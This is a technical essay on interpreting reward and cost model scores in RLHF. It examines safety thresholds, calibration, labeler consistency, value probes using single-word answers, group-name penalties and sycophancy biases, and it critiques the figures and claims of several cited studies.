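Suppose a safe response has a harm score of −1 and an unsafe one has a harm score of 1. The label terms in the training loss then add up to 0.63. Adding 4 to both scores doesn't change the comparison term but raises the label terms to 3.06, so only the label terms penalize the shift.

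Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero for every prompt. A crowdworker who marks a response unsafe is judging it more harmful than the imaginary one. Because all prompts share this zero point, their costs can be compared, and σ(C) is the predicted chance that a crowdworker would mark a response with cost C unsafe. At a cost of 1, that chance is 73%. The interpretation assumes that crowdworkers put the border at the same level of harm for every prompt, and that their labels are as noisy as their comparisons.

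A cost model whose zero separates harmless from harmful responses does not guarantee a safe assistant. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score zero or less, but they found this hard to enforce and constrained the average score instead. Nine responses that score −1 and one that scores 8 have an average of −0.1, so the average can be below zero even when one response is harmful.

Later researchers have not always explained why they use zero as the threshold between safe and harmful responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) keeps the safety labels and defines a response as safe if its cost is zero or less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the Bradley-Terry loss on harm comparisons, leaves out "additional loss terms", and still treats costs above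 zero as harmful. If the omitted terms include the ones with the safety labels, the loss does not determine where zero falls. Interpreting the sign of a cost model's output therefore requires knowing how the model was trained.

### Can comparisons drown out the labels?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the Safe RLHF loss over-penalizes safe responses because pairwise comparisons can outnumber safety labels. Five responses have five labels but ten possible pairs, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses. In their example, two responses are labeled safe, but labelers judge one slightly more harmful. If the safer one's cost is fixed at −0.9 and there are two comparisons for every label, the best cost for the other is about +0.1, which puts it on the unsafe side despite its safe label.

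The result depends on fixing the safer response's cost at −0.9. If both costs can vary, −10 for the safer response and −5 for the other satisfy the labels and the comparisons almost perfectly. The example also miscounts the labels. The Safe RLHF loss has one comparison term and two label terms for every pair, so the other response's best cost is −0.45, even with the safer one fixed at −0.9.

Pandit and colleagues make a numerical error in another calculation. They report a loss of 12.2 for a safe response with a cost of −0.916 and an unsafe one with a cost of 2.609. These costs are already in the right order, and the formula gives a loss of about 0.44. Swapping the two responses in the comparison term by mistake would give 3.96, so that would not explain the reported figure.

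Their experiments are stronger evidence. They replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on 2,500 examples labeled only as safe or unsafe. They applied both models to an assistant's responses to 1,000 prompts, and human experts checked the results. They also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that test whether a system can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that contain alarming words.

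| | Safe RLHF cost model | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Responses marked safe | 94 | 786 |
| Of those, safe according to experts | 86 | 714 |
| XSTest score (human judgments: 0.89) | 0.07 | 0.91 |

The experts confirmed at least 714 safe responses, so the cost model recognized at most 12% of the safe ones. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the response was advice to call a locksmith or wait. The cost model gave this response a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues blame sensitivity to keywords.

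These results show that zero was a bad cut-off for these responses, but not why. When the cost model marked a response safe, the experts agreed 91% of the time, about as often as when the classifier did. The costs might put the responses in a reasonable order but be too high overall, in which case a higher cut-off would fix much of the problem. The classifier also made mistakes. The experts judged 72 of the 786 responses it marked safe to be unsafe.

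### Two anchors for a mean and a spread

One anchor can fix the level of ordinary Bradley-Terry scores because the formula already sets the amount of noise, and therefore the scale. Reward models that learn a mean r and a standard deviation s for each response also need their scale fixed, which a single threshold can't do. Fang and colleagues prove that two thresholds are enough.

Suppose labelers report whether each response reaches a lower threshold τ₁, "acceptable", and a higher threshold τ₂, "good". If the response's perceived quality follows a normal distribution, the shares who answer yes are

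q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are 0 and 1. If 84% of labelers find a response acceptable and 50% find it good, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 69% find another response acceptable and 50% find it good, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2. Labelers disagree more about the second response, although its average quality is the same.

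The proof assumes that quality is normally distributed, that both thresholds are the same for every prompt and labeler, and that the labels and the comparisons reflect the same underlying quality. If some labelers are stricter than others, the model will treat the difference between them as uncertainty about the response.

In the experiments on real data, Fang and colleagues based the anchors on scores from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not on people's judgments of safety. They put the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores, so "good" meant that another model gave the response a high score. If that model was trained only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the anchors included the arbitrary offset in its scores for each prompt.

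The anchors usually improved accuracy. A three-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench with the ordinary loss and 82.1% with anchors from a Skywork reward model. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the ordinary loss did better, at 59.3%. The better of two versions with language-model judges reached 58.2%, and the Skywork version 56.3%. Part of the RewardBench gain may come from copying a stronger model's judgments. Accuracy on pairs also can't show whether the anchors fixed the level of the scores. Better evidence comes from a simulation in which the model with two anchors recovered the true means and variances, while the models trained only on preferences did not.

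### Scores learned from ratings

Developers can also train a reward model to predict ratings. Wang and colleagues had labelers rate each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4 and then compare the same responses in pairs. A 0 means "not helpful", a 3 "mostly helpful" and a 4 "perfectly helpful". A model trained on the ratings usually outputs numbers in that range, so developers can use the rating guide to interpret its scores. Wang and colleagues recommend such models for filtering data with an absolute cut-off, and Bradley-Terry models only for choosing among responses to the same prompt.

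The interpretable scale barely affected accuracy. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 out of 100 on RewardBench, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. But ratings are coarser than preferences. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, labelers still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

The meaning of a score depends on how these raters understood the scale. The model learns the average rating, so if half the raters would give an answer 4 and half would give it 0, the best prediction is 2, even though none of them would rate it 2. The developers also removed outlying ratings before averaging, which hides some of the disagreement.

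Further training can destroy the scale. The reward model with scores from −33.5 to 2.7 began as a rating model, and the researchers then trained it on comparisons. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when both kinds of score are trained together on a shared hidden state, each improves the other. But sharing a hidden state does not give the Bradley-Terry score a meaningful zero.

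A helpfulness rating also doesn't measure safety. The HelpSteer2 data contain no unsafe content, and the guide for comparing responses puts following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. The helpfulness model still scored 94.6 in RewardBench's safety category, which tests whether a reward model correctly ranks refusing and complying with unsafe requests. This ability probably came from the language model it started from. But the test checks only which of two responses scores higher. A model that gave a refusal 3.5 and a dangerous answer 3.0 would pass, even though a score of 3.0 means "mostly helpful".

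### Whether people prefer safer answers

The gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt can be interpreted without a fixed reference point, so it could still show which response is safer if people reliably preferred the safer one. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preferred, Not Safer*. More than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries compared answers from 13 language models to medical questions and rated each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative ratings for unsafe or misleading content. The table shows how each clinician rated the answer they chose relative to the one they rejected. It covers about 5,200 votes, with fewer for the last two criteria.

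| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Rated the same | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

On each safety criterion, the chosen answer was rated no higher than the rejected one in 39% to 46% of votes. In 19.8% of votes, the chosen answer was rated no higher on any of the criteria.

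The study's title overstates what these figures show. Most of the uninformative votes were ties, which a five-point scale produces easily. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians had chosen the safer answer 93% of the time. That figure may be too high, since clinicians may rate an answer generously after picking it. Still, the votes contain information about which answer is safer.

A clinician's vote for one answer over another doesn't show that the winner is safe. The most dangerous category was interpreting electrocardiograms, where 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness, mostly on accuracy. If every answer appeared in equally many pairs, both answers failed in at least about 80% of those pairs. A reward model trained on such votes would learn to score one failed answer above the other.

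Elhassan and colleagues also found that length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit between 0 and 1) of 0.59 against 0.55. They conclude that surface features outweigh safety. But the two groups overlap heavily, since all the features together reached only 0.73. Completeness is also hardly a surface feature in medicine, where a missing warning can hurt someone.

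### Harmless text scores 2.09 points higher

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, measured how much one reward model rewards harmlessness. They studied an open model from OpenAssistant before and after its developers trained it on about 160,000 pairs of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for 19 features, such as whether it was harmless, helpful or eloquent. The researchers then fitted the regression

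score = α_i + Σ β_τ · t(τ) + error,

where t(τ) is 1 if the text has feature τ and 0 otherwise, and α_i is a constant shared by both texts in pair i. After the training, β for harmlessness was 2.09. A harmless text therefore scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with the same other features. Before the training, the estimate was −0.85.

The regression removes prompt offsets because α_i absorbs any constant added to both scores in a pair. β depends only on the differences in score and features within each pair, so pairs in which both texts have the same harmlessness label provide no direct evidence about the harmlessness coefficient. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither text on helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so the estimate relies on a minority of the data.

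Because 2.09 is a gap between scores for the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula can convert it into a probability. σ(2.09) is about 0.89, so the model predicts that about 89% of labelers would choose the harmless text over an otherwise similar harmful one. Dividing the gap by 1.7, the temperature from the earlier made-up calibration test, would lower that figure to 77%. The figure could also be too high because 2.09 is an average. If the gap were 0.09 in half the pairs and 4.09 in the other half, the average probability would be 75%.

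The estimate does not justify judging a text by whether its score is positive or negative. Revel and colleagues found that most scores were around −1 for chosen and rejected texts alike, so a text that people preferred usually had a negative score. The figure of 2.09 also does not describe every pair, since the reward model scored the rejected text higher in 26% of them. GPT-4 Turbo's choice often differed from the human choice in the same cases, which suggests that some of the human labels were noisy or mistaken.

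### Choosing and checking a cut-off

Anyone who wants to use a score as a test for harm has to measure how well it separates harmful responses from harmless ones. This first requires a set of responses from the assistant that the test will screen. People should label each response as harmful or harmless, using a written definition and without seeing the scores. The set should include harmless answers with alarming words, like the one about the lock, and harmless text that mentions religions or ethnic groups, because some reward models give low scores to terms for these groups.

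The cut-off should be chosen on one part of the set and tested on prompts from another. With an ordinary reward model, prompt offsets will make any cut-off on the raw score less accurate. Subtracting the score of a standard refusal to the same prompt removes the offsets, but the result then depends on how good a refusal is as a reply to each prompt. Both versions are worth trying, and the one to keep is the one that makes fewer errors on new prompts.

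The best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Even for a perfectly calibrated Safe RLHF cost model, a cut-off of zero is right only if missing a harmful response is exactly as bad as flagging a harmless one. If a miss is ten times as bad, the rule should flag any response with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being harmful, which corresponds to a score above −2.3.

Error rates should be reported separately for each kind of prompt, as in this made-up test of 1,000 responses.

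| Kind of prompt | Harmful responses missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday advice | 10 of 20 (50%) | 24 of 480 (5%) |
| Medical questions | 16 of 40 (40%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
| Requests for dangerous instructions | 14 of 140 (10%) | 16 of 160 (10%) |
| All prompts | 40 of 200 (20%) | 88 of 800 (11%) |

The totals don't show how badly the rule works on medical questions. They also make a flag look more reliable than it would be in use. A fifth of all responses in this test are harmful, which is why as many as 65% of the flagged ones are. If only 1% of an assistant's responses were harmful and the overall error rates stayed the same, about 7% of flagged responses would be harmful.

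The failure rate for a small group of answers is uncertain even when no failures are found. Elhassan and colleagues found no failures among 41 answers about general surgery, but a true failure rate of 7% would still produce that result about one time in 20.

A new version of the reward model needs a new check, since retraining can move the whole range of scores. A new version of the assistant needs one too. When Pandit and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to another assistant, the Safe RLHF cost model marked 230 responses safe, up from 94, although neither the cost model nor its cut-off had changed.

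## Judging a model's values from its scores

People also use reward scores to support claims about values, for example that a system prizes love over freedom or looks down on some group of people. Such a claim could be about the labelers, the reward model, or the policy trained with it. Evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the others.

### Labelers, reward model and policy

Labelers' choices shape the reward model, but a labeler may choose without having a settled view, or follow written instructions that override their own view. The reward model also keeps tendencies of the language model it was built from, especially on questions the comparisons hardly cover. The policy depends on the reward model, but also on the reference model, the KL coefficient and how far training got.

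Suppose a reward model scores "love" above "freedom" as an answer to "What is the greatest thing ever?" The labelers may have preferred answers about love, or they may never have seen such a question, in which case the ranking could come from the text the base language model was trained on. A policy trained with this reward model may still answer "freedom".

### Whether labelers' choices express preferences

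Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labelers' answers don't reflect a genuine preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people who were asked the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers. Some people have no opinion and answer to be cooperative. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Labelers who answer consistently can also mean different things by "helpful", such as informative, comforting or practical, and asking them again would not reveal this.

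The researchers checked two datasets of human ratings for inconsistency. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harm, and a reworded version at 0. When the same person rated two prompts with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

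We can learn less about reward models from these results than the examples suggest, because the data are ratings and most reward models learn from comparisons between two replies. Someone whose ratings on a 100-point scale drift from day to day may still reliably pick the better of two replies. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are concerned about judgments on politics, harm or emotional support, and claims about a model's values rely on those same judgments.

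Random answers from labelers would weaken a reward model's apparent values without adding new ones. If 90% of labelers with a real preference choose reply A, the ideal score gap between A and the other reply is 2.2. If 30% of all labelers flip a coin instead, the share choosing A falls to 78% and the gap to 1.3, but A still scores higher. Answers that depend on wording or on the order of the replies are worse, because they shift scores in a consistent direction unrelated to anyone's values.

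There is some evidence that inconsistent labelers tend to give lower ratings. In the harm dataset, the more inconsistent half of the labelers rated about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

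### One-word answers about the greatest thing ever

The best-known claims about reward models' values come from the token search that Christian and colleagues ran on ten reward models. For the question about the greatest thing ever, GRM-Gemma2-2B's top answers included "love", "wonder", "hope", "joy" and "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as vivid as one's own. For GRM-Llama3.2-3B, "freedom", "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" ranked high. The researchers describe the second list as more individualistic.

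The top-ranked word in a list is weak evidence of what a reward model values. When the models scored the Wikipedia topics from EloEverything instead, "Unconditional love" ranked first for five of the ten, "Sports bra" for one, and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another. Ranking "Sports bra" first doesn't show that a model values sports bras above everything else, and the same caution should apply when the top word is a noble one.

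Averages over many words are more reliable than the scores of single words. The researchers matched tokens to a list of words that experts had rated from −5 (very negative) to +5 (very positive). Positive words scored higher as answers to the "greatest" question. In eight of the ten models, the score rose more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and in five models the score changed more steeply among negative words than among positive ones.

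Christian and colleagues compare this with framing effects in people, who focus more on good features when choosing an option and on bad features when rejecting one. They suggest that reward models may be less sensitive to differences among harmful responses because labelers are asked to pick the better response, never the worse one. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the experiment changed the question given to the reward model, not the one given to labelers. A simpler explanation is that "murder" and "mildew" are both plainly wrong answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so there is little reason to score them far apart.

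The researchers also report that common words score higher than they should. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant positive relation between word frequency and score.

| Prompt | Frequency alone | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Positive words are more common in English, which explains much of why common words score higher when the prompt asks for the "best" or "greatest" thing. The remaining effect is strongest when the prompt asks for the worst thing ever. Christian and colleagues suspect that the base language model's tendency to give common words high probability carries over into the reward scores. Labelers may also prefer ordinary words to obscure ones, and this analysis can't distinguish between the two explanations.

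### A low score can mean a poor answer

Christian and colleagues found that many tokens scored low for both the "best" prompt and the "worst" prompt, and a few scored high for both. If a reward model treated "best" and "worst" as simple opposites, tokens that scored low for one prompt would score high for the other.

| | Scores low as the worst thing | Scores high as the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
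| **Scores high as the best thing** | "love", "happiness", "joy" | "depends", "subjective", "sonder" |
| **Scores low as the best thing** | Fragments of computer code | "war", "murder", "cruelty" |

A low score under one prompt can mean either that the reward model rates the thing named as bad or that the token is a bad answer. When the prompt asks for the best thing, a fragment of code and the word "murder" can both rank near the bottom, but only "murder" rises when the prompt asks for the worst thing. Subtracting a token's "worst" score from its "best" score separates the two cases.

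This contrast matters most for the study's most troubling finding, that words for groups of people score very low. When GRM-Llama3.2-3B scored tokens as answers to what the greatest thing ever is, only a piece of code scored lower than "homosexuals". Visitors to the EloEverything website ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The researchers describe these results as a systematic devaluation of identity groups.

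Both of those results come from positive questions alone. The appendix's rankings, which combine the "best" and "worst" scores, change the interpretation. If a reward model's scores reflected condemnation of a group, the group's name should score much higher as the worst thing than as the best. No group's name is among the twenty most extreme tokens in this direction for any of the ten models, and those lists consist of words such as "war", "cancer", "abuse" and "genocide".

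Names of groups appear instead among the tokens with the lowest combined scores, which the model scores as bad answers to both questions. For GRM-Gemma2-2B, 14 of the bottom 20 tokens name an ethnic, national, religious or sexual group, not counting slurs. The lowest is "Jews", but the list also includes "Germans" and "Whites". In a separate search for low-scoring answers of two or three tokens, the researchers noticed "Jews" among the results for both the "greatest" and the "worst" question.

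The evidence shows that some of these reward models penalise merely naming a group, sometimes more heavily than they penalise nonsense. It doesn't show that they rate the groups as terrible things. A low score is appropriate when the question is about the worst thing ever, since naming a group would be hateful. When the question is about the greatest thing ever, naming a group is at best odd and at worst a claim of superiority, but neither explains why a group's name should score below a random word.

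Christian and colleagues suggest that this pattern may arise because names of groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses, so a reward model trained for harmlessness learns to penalise the names themselves. Hate-speech detectors can similarly flag harmless sentences that contain words such as "Muslim" or "mosque". The researchers call the result linguistic erasure. They did not test the explanation against the training data, and they note that poor documentation makes it hard to trace such behaviour to its source.

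The comparison with the website has other weaknesses, some of which the researchers list. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a different question from the one used for the models. The rankings also differed widely for harmless topics. "Universe" ranked first among visitors and 320th on average among the models, while "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th and 5,913th.

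A stronger test would use full answers that naturally mention a group. For instance, an evaluator could ask for a short biography of a violinist and score versions that differ only in whether the violinist is Jewish, Muslim or Swedish. If the versions about one group scored lower across many such prompts, the reward model would be penalising that group in the kind of text an assistant writes.

### Agency and communion

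The 2026 follow-up by Christian and colleagues started from the contrast between "freedom" and "love" and tests a claim about values more carefully. It uses two categories from psychology, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals and achievement, with words such as "success", "skills" and "freedom". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "friends", "family" and "love". Psychologists had already compiled and validated a dictionary for both, so the researchers didn't choose the words to fit their result.

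The researchers tested the same ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. The 54 prompts were variations on the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" questions, 27 of each. For each prompt and model, they ranked the words by score and took the median rank of each category.

On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On negative prompts, both differences reversed. Cohen's d was 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the groups' averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation, so the two families overlap a great deal. If the data followed bell curves with equal spread, a random value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

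The difference is also relative. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups, so it would be wrong to say that Llama-based reward models value agency above communion.

Several design choices protect the result from the problems of raw scores. Ranking the words separately for each prompt and model removes the offset and scale. Every model ranked the same words, so differences in vocabulary size don't matter. The negative prompts rule out familiarity as an explanation. If Llama-based models scored agency words higher only because those words were more familiar, they would also have ranked them higher when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, but they ranked them lower.

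The same check weakens some of the study's other findings. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Those three differences could come from a general tendency to score certain words higher, which isn't evidence of a value.

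### Where the difference comes from

Leaderboard models differ in training data and methods as well as base model. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs, settings and Bradley-Terry loss. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

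Each reward model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based one raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". We would expect this if the preference data pulled both models towards a common ranking without fully overriding where each had started.

The researchers then trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data reduced the gap at the end of training, and they estimate that mitigating it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more. But they fixed the random seeds, so the runs don't show how much the gap would vary by chance, and the estimate is rough.

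It also doesn't hold for every base model. Reward models built on Qwen2.5 3B ranked communion words even higher, relative to agency words, than Gemma-based ones did. This difference didn't narrow during training on the Skywork data, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from the other dataset. A large gap also remained between the Gemma-based and Llama-based GRM models, although their developer had trained them on more than 630,000 pairs. The GRM training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its biases.

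The difference began in the language models themselves. The researchers ranked the words by the log-probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them, and found the same pattern, including the reversal on negative prompts. The pattern was already present in the versions trained only to predict text, before instruction tuning. When they compared language models from the two families using the mixture-weighted log-ratio, "Freedom" was more characteristic of Llama than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

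Together, these results are good evidence that reward models inherit a ranking of words from their base models, but weaker evidence that they inherit a value. The 54 prompts are rewordings of two questions, so they test whether the result holds across phrasings but not across subjects. The answers were also single words, whereas reward models train on full replies. A Llama-based model that ranks "freedom" near the top may not favour individual goals when a user asks whether to move abroad or stay near an ageing parent.

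Ranks also don't show how much the words' scores differ. If fifty words score within 0.1 of one another, a word can move many places without changing any predicted preference by more than about 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator could connect the finding to choices people would notice by writing pairs of full replies to everyday dilemmas, with one reply stressing independence and the other relationships, and comparing the score gaps across base models.

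### Measuring tendencies with pairs of full answers

Some recent work tests reward models on answers closer to those an assistant would give. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, mostly by checking which of several answers to the same question scored highest. The offset and scale of the scores don't affect which answer that is.

In one test, the user's question included a suggested answer. The researchers kept only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion, then counted how often it favored the suggested answer.

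| Reward model | Agrees with a correct suggestion | Agrees with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 96% | 24% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | nearly 100% | 58% |
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 60% | 63% |

The two columns need to be read together. The AllenAI model nearly always agreed with correct users but also agreed with most wrong ones. The older DeBERTa model agreed at about the same rate whether the user was right or wrong. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, so the differences among them suggest that the base model's family or size matters here too.

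The researchers also tried to remove this tendency by deleting a single direction from the reward model's hidden state. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without side effects, such as less agreement with correct users. The method worked better for simpler biases, including one against hedged answers. All five models tended to score a confident wrong answer above the same answer when it expressed doubt. Putting doubt in front of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

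A bias can also reverse between generations of models. When Fein and colleagues lengthened correct answers to school mathematics problems, the DeBERTa model scored them above wrong answers more often than before, but several newer reward models did so less often, perhaps because their developers had worked to remove a preference for long answers. A general claim such as "reward models favor long answers" therefore needs the name of a model and a date.

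Their evidence about writing style is weaker. They correlated reward scores with how typical each response was of a particular language model's writing, compared with other models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, with some between 0.2 and 0.4. But the main analysis pooled raw scores for 4,800 responses, two for each of 2,400 prompts, so differences in prompt offsets could have created or hidden part of the effect. Correlating the difference in scores within each pair with the difference in style would avoid this problem.

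### Describing a reward model in words

The tests described so far look for tendencies that researchers already suspected. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) introduced ARGO, a method for trying to find a reward model's criteria without naming them in advance. ARGO searches for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. One language model writes candidate rubrics, and a second uses each rubric to judge pairs of responses. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write rubrics that make the second model's judgments match the reward model's preference probabilities.

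Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models. One learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The rubric for the first rewarded a confident tone, acceptance of the user's premise, and concrete results, "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The rubric for the second put more weight on following instructions exactly, avoiding invented facts, and refusing briefly.

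Ordinary users and experts judged different prompts and responses, and the researchers say that the rubrics reflect this as well as differences between the groups themselves. The rubrics therefore don't establish that ordinary users value flattery and experts value honesty. To compare the groups' values, developers would have to give them the same pairs of responses to judge.

A rubric for a reward model can also leave out much of what its labelers wanted. For the ordinary users, rubrics trained on the reward model's preferences agreed with that model on about 76% of new pairs, while rubrics trained directly on the users' choices reached only about 64%. The researchers think the reward model smooths out noise in the human labels. It may also smooth out real differences between people, since it gives each response a single score for everyone.

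A rubric can predict preferences without identifying their causes. If confident answers in the data also tend to be more complete, a rubric that rewards confidence can predict preferences that are based on completeness. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by editing the responses. The system reads a pair of responses and proposes behaviours that might explain the reward model's preference, such as giving a concrete example. A language model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

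Explanations written by GPT-4o passed both tests 35% to 38% of the time, compared with about 25% if each edit moved the score up or down at random. After He and colleagues trained their system on the results of such edits, 38% to 48% of its explanations passed, depending on the reward model and on which language model wrote the explanations. The trained systems still predicted which response the reward model preferred with 82% to 92% accuracy, so an explanation can predict a preference well without identifying what caused it. Clumsy rewrites may account for some of the failures.

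A rubric such as ARGO's is best used as a list of hypotheses. For example, one could test its claim about confidence by rewriting answers to sound more or less confident while keeping their facts the same. Sodhi and colleagues describe a case where the evidence is easier to check. A reward model for web pages gave a higher score to a page with a stronger layout even though some of its buttons were broken. They point out that human preferences "are not automatically human intent". The people who judged those pages were comparing how they looked, and would presumably still want working buttons.

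### From the reward model to the policy

Even a well-tested claim about a reward model doesn't show what a policy trained with that model will do. Suppose a reward model scores "freedom" 0.5 points above "love", and these are the only two possible answers. The table gives the chance that the optimal policy answers "freedom".

| Chance under the reference model | With β = 1 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
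| 60% | 71% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 29% | 97% |

With β = 1, the policy in the second row usually answers "love", although the reward model scores "freedom" higher. With β = 0.1, the reward dominates, and both policies nearly always answer "freedom". Someone could therefore misjudge the reward model from the policies' answers alone, or the policies from the scores alone.

The highest-scoring text may also be text that no policy would write. Christian and colleagues searched for long answers with high scores under GRM-Gemma2-2B and found ungrammatical strings full of praise, stray formatting marks and capital letters. They say it remains unclear how the biases they found interact with the base model and the KL penalty.

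In the follow-up, Christian and colleagues write that the agency and communion bias appears in downstream language models. They didn't train policies with the reward models, so their evidence is the reward models' top ten tokens. The concern is still reasonable, because if developers use Llama for both the reward model and the policy, Llama's biases can enter the trained policy through both the reference model and the reward. A stronger KL penalty would limit only the reward's contribution.

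An experiment could separate the reward model's contribution from the reference model's. Developers would train four policies, one for each pairing of a Llama or Gemma reference model with a reward model built on Llama or Gemma, using the same preference data and KL coefficient. They would compare the policies' full answers to ordinary questions with those of the two reference models. If changing only the reward model's base shifted the answers towards agency or communion, the ranking the reward model inherited from its base would have affected the policy.
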